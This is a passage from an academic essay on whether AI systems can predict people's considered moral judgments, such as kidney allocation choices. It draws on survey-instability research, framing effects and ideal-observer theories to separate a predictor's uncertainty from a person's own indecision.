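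AI systems have predicted this kind of indecision poorly. The language models that Dickerson and colleagues tested rarely chose to flip a coin, and they rarely chose replacements for that option, such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The researchers also fine-tuned four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and had them predict each person's next ten. The best model's accuracy was 77% when people had to choose a patient and 66% when they could flip a coin. The fine-tuned models did predict coin flips, but more than 60% of those predictions were for cases in which the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the coin flips that people chose.

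The lower accuracy isn't necessarily due to flaws in the models. A third option makes guessing harder, and people may be inconsistent about when they choose to flip a coin. No one saw the same pair of patients twice, so the study can't show how often people would have chosen the coin again or how close 66% is to the highest achievable accuracy.

A predictor's uncertainty about a person is also different from the person's own indecision. If the evidence doesn't show which of two patients someone favours, the predictor should give each a 50% chance. If the person is likely to refuse to choose, it should give "undecided" a high probability. When the only possible answers are the two patients, both cases produce a 50% forecast, although learning more about the person would help in the first case, and in the second there may be no preference to learn.

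Allowing "undecided" has drawbacks. Someone still has to get the kidney, and people may use the option to avoid a difficult judgment they could make. It can also group people who would flip a coin, perhaps because they definitely believe both patients deserve an equal chance, with people who need more information to decide. Offering these as separate answers would make the data more useful. Boerstler and colleagues also note that the choice still matters to the patients when the decision-maker is indifferent.

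### Whether to score predictors on plain replies

The main argument for scoring predictors against people's actual answers is that anyone can check the result. A developer who claims to predict someone's better judgment can dismiss every failed prediction as the person's mistake. This excuse isn't available when the target is the person's actual answer, and researchers don't have to agree on what counts as a mistake.

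Researchers are far from agreeing on how to tell which choices are mistakes. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of detecting choices that a better decision-maker with the same goals would make differently. They looked for misunderstandings of the options, for low confidence, and for the same pattern of choices in a similar task where it is clearly an error. In experiments on risk with more than 4,000 people, the three methods identified different choices as faulty. People who reported low confidence were often close to indifferent, or just unsure whether things would turn out well. A system that treated low confidence as a sign of error would therefore overrule many people who had made no mistake.

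The argument against plain replies is that they reward a predictor for copying people's errors. The digital twins lost accuracy when they knew how many African countries were in the United Nations and the people they imitated did not. For the person in the table, a predictor can get from 55% to 65% only by learning how the wording sways that person. If a hospital then used the system's prediction of the next answer to decide who gets the kidney, whoever wrote the form could choose the patient through its wording.

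This is a good reason not to act automatically on a predicted reply, but a weaker reason not to test predictors against replies. A predictor that has learned how wording affects someone can also help identify when their verdict depends on it, which one trained only on their usual answers could not do. Developers could score its forecasts on plain replies under several wordings, and separately set a rule for acting on those forecasts that is stricter when more is at stake. Boerstler and colleagues think that it might not matter much if someone wavers between a candy bar and a piece of fruit, but that nobody should allocate a kidney on a whim.

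## Whether unstable answers mean there is no considered judgment

Unstable answers don't show that a person has no considered judgment, because people can express a settled view erratically. People can also repeat the same answer for years without having a settled view. But in some hard cases there may be no fact about what a person would conclude on reflection, because equally good ways of reflecting could lead them to different verdicts.

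### The same dispute about political opinions

Political scientists have disagreed about a version of this question since 1964, when Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and picked an answer almost at random to be polite.

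Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued instead that people have real opinions, but vague questions and answer options make it hard to express those opinions consistently. Achen estimated how much error the vagueness caused and found that this error explained nearly all of the inconsistency in the earlier data.

The agreement figure fits both accounts. If 30% of people have a fixed opinion and the other 70% flip a coin each time, 65% will give the same answer twice. But the figure would also be 65% if everyone had an opinion and gave it 77% of the time.

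Converse also found that people's first answers predicted their third answers about as well as their second answers did. That would happen if some people never changed their minds and the rest answered at random. According to Heise's three-wave formulas, it would also happen if each person's view stayed the same and noise affected each interview equally.

Asking the same question many more times helps to distinguish the two accounts. On each hard choice in Boerstler and colleagues' second kidney study, 15 to 23 of the 52 people never changed their answer. Average stability was 86 to 88%. If everyone else had chosen at random with equal odds, it would have been below 80%, even allowing for the uneven splits that chance produces in short runs. Most of the people who changed their answers must therefore have leaned one way, so at least for these moral choices, people don't divide sharply into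 those with fixed views and those with none.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, reject both Converse's account and Achen's. They think most people hold a mixture of *considerations*, meaning reasons for favouring one side or the other, and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. Those they have thought about recently come to mind more easily. Zaller and Feldman describe a teacher who strongly supported higher government spending in one interview, because schools badly needed money. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts, because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools.

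The kidney volunteer could be like this teacher. Suppose 80% of the volunteer's considerations favour patient A, and each answer depends on whichever one comes to mind. The volunteer will pick A 80% of the time. If three considerations come to mind and the majority decides, that rises to about 90%. Thinking longer should therefore make answers steadier, unless something about the question keeps bringing the same considerations to mind.

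To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman asked people in two interviews, a month apart, what they were thinking about as they answered three policy questions. Of the people whose remarks were evenly split between the two sides, 50 to 59% gave the same answer both times, compared with 87 to 96% of those whose remarks all favoured one side. However, the evenly split groups contained only 7 to 11 people each, and everyone in this comparison made their remarks after answering. Some may have been justifying the answer they had just given, in which case anyone who changed sides would have offered reasons for both. The difference was smaller among other participants, who avoided this problem by giving their thoughts before they answered. Zaller and Feldman think errors in classifying the remarks mostly explain why the difference was smaller.

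They also found that conflicting remarks within an interview hardly predicted whether someone would change their answer. The important conflicts were between interviews. The teacher sounded sure both times, so feeling no conflict is weak evidence that a person would give the same answer next month.

### Randomness and construction

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, suggest that some inconsistency would remain even if people had clear opinions and researchers asked perfect questions. They asked people the same two-option question twice within a few minutes, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer. Rewriting four questions to follow best practice made no reliable difference, which is evidence against the view that bad questions cause most of the inconsistency.

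Jenke and King attribute much of the inconsistency to randomness in how people make decisions. In one experiment, they told participants that candidate A had a 75% chance of being better for them and the country than candidate B, then had them vote for four offices. Anyone trying to pick the better candidate should have chosen A every time, but 45% did not. Across eight experiments of this kind, about half of the participants mixed their choices.

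This is good evidence that people don't always choose the option they believe is probably better, but weaker evidence about people who change their answers without noticing. Someone casting four votes in a row may split them on purpose, perhaps to hedge, whereas the kidney volunteer doesn't decide in advance to choose patient B in two sessions out of ten.

Other researchers doubt that people have a fully formed preference before they are asked. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often construct preferences when asked for them. Ways of asking that should be equivalent can produce different rankings of the same options. For example, people may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if the ranking depends on the method. In a moral case, the volunteer might choose patient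 A for the kidney but score patient B higher when asked how much each deserves it.

Preferences that people construct while deciding may still vary around something more lasting. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to their earlier level within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Simon et al. conclude that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But since the preferences returned to their earlier level, people must have kept something from one occasion to the next.

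These accounts have different implications for the volunteer who picks patient A eight times and patient B twice:

| Account | What the volunteer has | What more thought would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion (Converse) | No view about the two patients | Produce a view for the first time |
| Measurement error (Achen) | One view that the form captures badly | Less than a clearer form would |
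| Mixed considerations (Zaller and Feldman) | Reasons on both sides, with more for A | Bring more of the reasons to mind at once |
| Construction (Slovic) | Materials for a ranking, but no finished one | Produce a ranking that may depend on the method |
| Random choice (Jenke and King) | A lean towards A, followed only some of the time | Remove some of the randomness |

None of these accounts rules out a considered judgment, because the volunteer may not have reached it yet. Even if Converse were right and the volunteer had no opinion today, every good way of thinking about the two patients might lead them to choose A. Their considered judgment would then already be settled, even though they had not yet formed it.

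### The argument from instability

The argument that unstable answers reveal the lack of a considered judgment has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's answers vary with factors that they themselves regard as irrelevant.
2. If a person had a determinate considered judgment, the answers they gave under good conditions for thinking would agree.
3. Their answers do not agree even under good conditions.
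4. So the person has no determinate considered judgment.

The conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone. The premise about irrelevant factors rules out the easy reply that people think the order of the cases matters. If they did, they could have one settled view for each order, and different answers would not be a sign of indecision.

There is plenty of evidence that people's answers depend on factors that *researchers* regard as irrelevant. Most people would probably agree that order is irrelevant, since it is hard to imagine someone arguing that diverting a boxcar becomes worse because they have just read about pushing a hiker. Wording is a less clear case. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, for example, Horvath and Wiegmann asked moral philosophers and laypeople about a man on a pier who could make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers but towards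 a fisherman. Some participants read that this would result in the five being saved, and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed.

The wording reliably affected laypeople's answers but not philosophers'. One reader suggested that "saved" and "killed" make people imagine different intentions, which might matter morally. Horvath and Wiegmann replied that nothing in the story suggests that the man wants to kill the fisherman. They are probably right about the story, but since people can disagree about whether the change of wording matters, researchers should ask participants what they think instead of deciding for them.

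The experiment tested five framing effects. When these were combined, framing influenced both groups, and the largest effect came from a version of the disease problem. Changing the perspective from which people saw a case made no detectable difference to either group. Horvath and Wiegmann think the perspective effect probably doesn't exist, which casts doubt on the earlier finding that philosophers and other people answer differently about "you" and Jim.

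Some people's answers to some hard cases depend on things they would call irrelevant, but this isn't true of moral judgments in general. People hardly ever changed their answers to the easy kidney choices.

### Whether a settled view would produce matching answers

A determinate judgment need not produce matching answers, because good conditions may not remove all noise. Jenke and King found that people who spent only two seconds on a question were about as inconsistent as if they had flipped a coin. Inconsistency fell as people took longer, up to about ten seconds, and then levelled off at 22%. Nobody in the study thought for close to an afternoon, so inconsistency might be lower after careful reflection, but it would be surprising if it were zero.

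Someone convinced that patient A should get the kidney might still answer B by mistake one time in ten. If asked the same question ten times, that person would have only about a 35% chance of giving the same answer every time.

A better version of the premise would say that a person with a determinate judgment would *usually* give the same answer after reflecting under good conditions, whatever their starting point. This is the convergence test with an allowance for noise. Suppose one person picks A 90% of the time after reflecting, whichever of two cases they read first. Another reflects too, but picks A 90% of the time when they read one case first and B 90% of the time when they read the other first. Both people would look equally consistent within either order, but only the first has a usual answer that doesn't depend on the order.

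The revised premise makes the argument much harder to complete, because it now needs evidence that the answers people usually reach after good reflection depend on where they started. There is little reason to expect this in easy cases, since people's answers already agree without special reflection. Nobody has run the experiment for hard cases.

The argument therefore fails as an argument about moral judgment in general. For hard cases it has a gap, which future evidence might fill.

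### Whether experts' answers were considered judgments

The order of the cases affects even philosophers' answers, but the philosopher Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that the early studies of philosophers did not test their considered judgments.

Rini starts by asking why some philosophers' answers to trolley cases change depending on which case comes first. This is odd because a philosopher who has taught and written about the trolley problem should be able to remember their usual answer and give it again in either order, even if some irrelevant factor influenced that answer when they first formed it.

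Rini considers several explanations for the unstable answers. Some participants may not have known the cases, or may have rushed through the survey without recognising them. Others may have deliberately avoided taking a position until they had to choose one on the survey. Their answers would not be evidence about philosophers' considered judgments. More troublingly, some philosophers may waver over these cases. But if they know that they waver, they won't treat their answers as considered judgments, and Rawls's conditions would exclude those answers anyway. Rini concludes that the results threaten philosophers' expertise only if some of them waver without knowing it.

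There is some evidence that people can tell when their judgments are unstable. Rini cites a 2010 experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright in which the order of the cases had less influence on judgments that people felt confident about. But Zaller and Feldman's teacher seems to have been confident both times. And the philosophers who told Schwitzgebel and Cushman that they had a stable opinion were not detectably less affected by order, which makes it harder to believe that order affected only people who knew they were undecided.

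Rini proposes surveying the same philosophers twice, asking how confident they are and letting them say that they have no settled view. This would show whether the answers they regard as considered are stable, but not why. A philosopher who gave the same confident answer ten years apart might have good reasons for it, or might just remember it.

### Steady answers without a settled view

An undecided person can look perfectly consistent just by remembering their first answer. Suppose a volunteer has no preference between the two patients, flips a coin in the first session, and repeats that answer in every later session. Their retest agreement is 100%, but they would have favoured the other patient just as consistently if the coin had landed the other way.

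Habit can also keep people's answers steady when they haven't thought the question through. A hospital administrator may always give an available kidney to whoever has waited longest, because that was the rule when they were trained. If they have never wondered whether the rule is fair, their steady answers don't show whether they would keep it after thinking about it.

The form of a question can also make answers steady. McElfresh and colleagues made people choose between two patients whose drinking differed by one drink a week. Those people may have had a definite judgment that both patients deserved an equal chance, but the forced choice didn't let them say so.

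That example also shows that people can give divided answers and still have a definite judgment. Someone who would conclude, however long they thought about it, that two patients have equal claims might choose each of them half the time, so their answers would look random even though their view was clear.

Challenging a person's steady answer is a better test of whether it is considered than asking the same question again. The test is not conclusive, because a stubborn person may resist every challenge without thinking about it.

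### Unreliable judgments and indeterminate ones

Sinnott-Armstrong argues from framing effects that our immediate moral judgments are unreliable, and McDonald and colleagues defend his argument. This is different from claiming that people have no determinate considered judgments. A bathroom scale that shows a different weight each time is unreliable because the person standing on it has an actual weight that the readings can get wrong.

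A judgment can be determinate and still be an unreliable guide to moral truth, if there is such a thing. Someone brought up to despise a neighbouring people might condemn marriages with them however carefully they thought about it. A predictor could know exactly what this person would judge, even if the judgment were badly wrong. Conversely, it might be true that patient A should get the kidney, although the volunteer could reasonably judge either way.

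A person's first answer can also be an unreliable guide to their considered judgment. Horvath and Wiegmann point out that framing is a problem even for philosophers who think our reactions to imaginary cases reveal only our own commitments. We can be mistaken about those commitments, and a framing effect can hide them from us.

The distinction matters for prediction because researchers can make unreliable answers more reliable. They can ask the question in several ways, give people more time or leave out answers from days when something upset them. If the volunteer would choose A after any good process of reflection, these steps should bring their answers closer to A. But the steps can't reveal which patient the volunteer would favour if no fact settles that.

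### What an improved version of the person would judge

To say that there is a fact about a person's considered judgment, we need to explain what makes it a fact. The best-known explanations come from philosophers who define what is right or good by what someone in an ideal position would think.

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an *ideal observer* would approve of it. This observer would know all the non-moral facts, imagine them vividly and be impartial, calm and consistent, but would otherwise be an ordinary person. In 1986 Peter Railton suggested that what is good for someone is what an improved version of them would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller feels ill and craves milk, not realising that they are dehydrated and that milk would make it worse. A better-informed version of the traveller would want them to want water.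 In a 1994 book, Michael Smith similarly argued that we have reason to do what we would advise ourselves to do if we were fully rational.

Firth, Railton and Smith were asking what is right or good, but their idea is easy to adapt to predicting a person's opinions. The volunteer's considered judgment about the kidney would be the one that a better-informed, calmer and more careful version of the volunteer would make. Smith expected fully rational people to agree with one another, but prediction requires only that different improved versions of the same person would agree.

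Several philosophers have doubted that an improved version of a person can do this job. David Sobel argued in 1994 that an adviser would have to know what it is like to live very different lives, and that one mind may not be able to hold all of that knowledge at once. Someone who has lived through five years of dialysis can't also know what it is like to hear about dialysis for the first time. What the adviser experiences first could also change how they understand what comes later.

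In 1995 Connie Rosati argued that acquiring all this information might change someone's character so much that they no longer spoke for the original person. If the volunteer's improved self has absorbed the experience of thousands of patients and cares about things the volunteer has never heard of, it is not obvious why the volunteer should regard that self's verdict as their own.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why we should care about ideal conditions. Good light is better for judging colours because people see the actual colours more accurately in it. We could defend being calm and fully informed in the same way if these conditions helped people find moral truths that exist independently of anyone's judgment. But this defence doesn't work for a theory that makes moral truth depend on what ideal judges think. Its conditions may seem chosen just to produce plausible verdicts.

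Part of Enoch's objection doesn't apply to a predictor, because the volunteer, or whoever is asking, can want to know what the volunteer's improved judgment would be even if that judgment doesn't make anything right. *Ideals From A Distance*, a dissertation on moral and political theory, discusses the complaints that idealised advice is alienating and that its justification is ad hoc, and argues that nothing is generally wrong with idealising. But someone still has to choose which improvements to make.

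### When good ways of reflecting disagree

Suppose the volunteer could spend a week either studying survival rates or talking to people on dialysis. Both would give them accurate and relevant information. They would favour patient A, who would gain more years of life, after studying survival rates, but patient B, who has waited longer, after talking to people on dialysis.

Even a volunteer who is given both kinds of information can't tell from the facts alone how much weight each one deserves. They also have to start with one kind, which may affect how they interpret the other. If they meet the patients first, they might see the survival tables as a cold way of looking at people's lives, whereas if they study the tables first, they might hear the patients' stories as moving exceptions.

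Letting the volunteer decide which way of reflecting to trust may not settle the question, though it seems respectful. The volunteer may be as undecided about this as about the kidney, and their choice may depend on the same passing influences. Asking an improved version of the volunteer doesn't help either, because we would first have to decide which improvements to make. Each version would probably recommend the way of reflecting that produced it, whether that was meeting the patients or studying the tables.

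These differences may disappear with enough time. After a year, the volunteer might reach the same verdict whichever week came first. For difficult moral cases, there is very little evidence either way.

An intermediate view is that reflection sometimes settles what a person thinks and sometimes doesn't. On this view, a judgment is determinate if every acceptable way of reflecting would lead the person to the same verdict, and indeterminate if acceptable ways would lead to different ones. Many people treat vague words in a similar way. A man with no hair is bald wherever we reasonably draw the line, but whether a man with thinning hair is bald depends on where we draw it.

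One example of a determinate judgment is the condemnation of someone who deliberately poisons an innocent co-worker, a case from Kumar and May. Almost anyone would condemn this whether they thought about it alone, discussed it with friends, studied the effects of the poison or met the victim's family. They might sometimes press the wrong button on a survey, but that would be noise, and they would correct it if a researcher pointed it out.

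In the second hard kidney choice in Boerstler and colleagues' study, one patient has waited longer and the other would gain more years of life. A volunteer's judgment about this choice could be indeterminate. If the volunteer would favour the first patient after a week with people on dialysis and the second after a week studying the survival rates, and both are acceptable ways of reflecting, there is no further fact about which patient the volunteer really favours. Nobody has tested whether any actual volunteer is like this.

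A judgment can also be partly determinate. Suppose the case included a third patient, who would gain only one year of life and had just joined the waiting list. The volunteer might reject this patient after any acceptable kind of reflection, even though their choice between the other two depended on how they reflected. They would then have a considered judgment about whom not to choose.

The weakness of this view is that it depends on what counts as "acceptable". If we allow hypnosis and propaganda, almost every judgment becomes indeterminate, because someone could talk the volunteer into anything. Many more judgments become determinate if we allow only reflection that prioritizes saving the most years of life, but only because we have already taken a side. A reasonable rule would exclude methods that work equally well for any conclusion or rely on false information. We could also ask the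 volunteer beforehand which methods they would reject even if told they would like the verdict.

These rules leave some uncertainty about which methods are acceptable, and so about which judgments are determinate. We can still know that the volunteer would condemn the poisoner without an exact list of acceptable methods. Such a list matters most in close cases, where we already had reason to doubt that there was a single answer.

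When no fact settles the matter, the volunteer can still make a decision. They might think about the two patients, find that the reasons don't settle it, and commit to giving priority to waiting time. Afterwards there may be a clear fact about what they think, but they will have created it by deciding. It would be misleading to say that they had all along favoured the patient who had waited longer.

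### What an AI system could know about an undecided person

If a person's judgment is determinate, an AI system might work it out before the person does. It could learn which considerations they find convincing, allow for the effects of wording and mood, and predict what they would conclude after reflection. That prediction could be correct even if the person's next answer doesn't match their considered judgment.

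If the judgment is indeterminate, the system can at most predict the range of answers and what would lead to each. It might predict that the volunteer would choose A after studying the survival rates and B after meeting the patients. These predictions could be very useful to a hospital or to the volunteer, but neither answer would be the volunteer's one real judgment.

This makes a forecast such as "60% for patient A" ambiguous. It could mean that the volunteer has a determinate judgment and the system assigns a 60% probability to its being A, in which case more information about the volunteer should move the figure towards 0 or 100%. Or it could mean that 60% of the acceptable ways of reflecting would lead to A, in which case the figure could stay at 60% even with complete information about the volunteer. A system should report the probability and the share separately, along with its criteria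 for acceptable ways of reflecting.

Researchers could partly check such reports by randomly assigning people to different ways of reflecting. Suppose 70% of people choose A after studying survival rates and 50% choose A after meeting patients. Apart from sampling error and noise, the verdicts of at least 20% of people must depend on how they reflect. If both ways of reflecting are acceptable, a system that assigned everyone a single considered judgment would be wrong about at least that many people.

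The claim is much harder to check for one person, because the volunteer can't study the survival rates, forget them, and then meet the patients as if for the first time. Researchers would have to rely on what happened to similar people, or on the system's own simulations of the volunteer. If the simulations always ended in the same verdict, that might be because the volunteer's judgment is determinate, or because the system simulates everyone reaching that verdict. Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest that the second possibility is a real risk, since their digital twins gave answers too close to what the language model would say for anybody.
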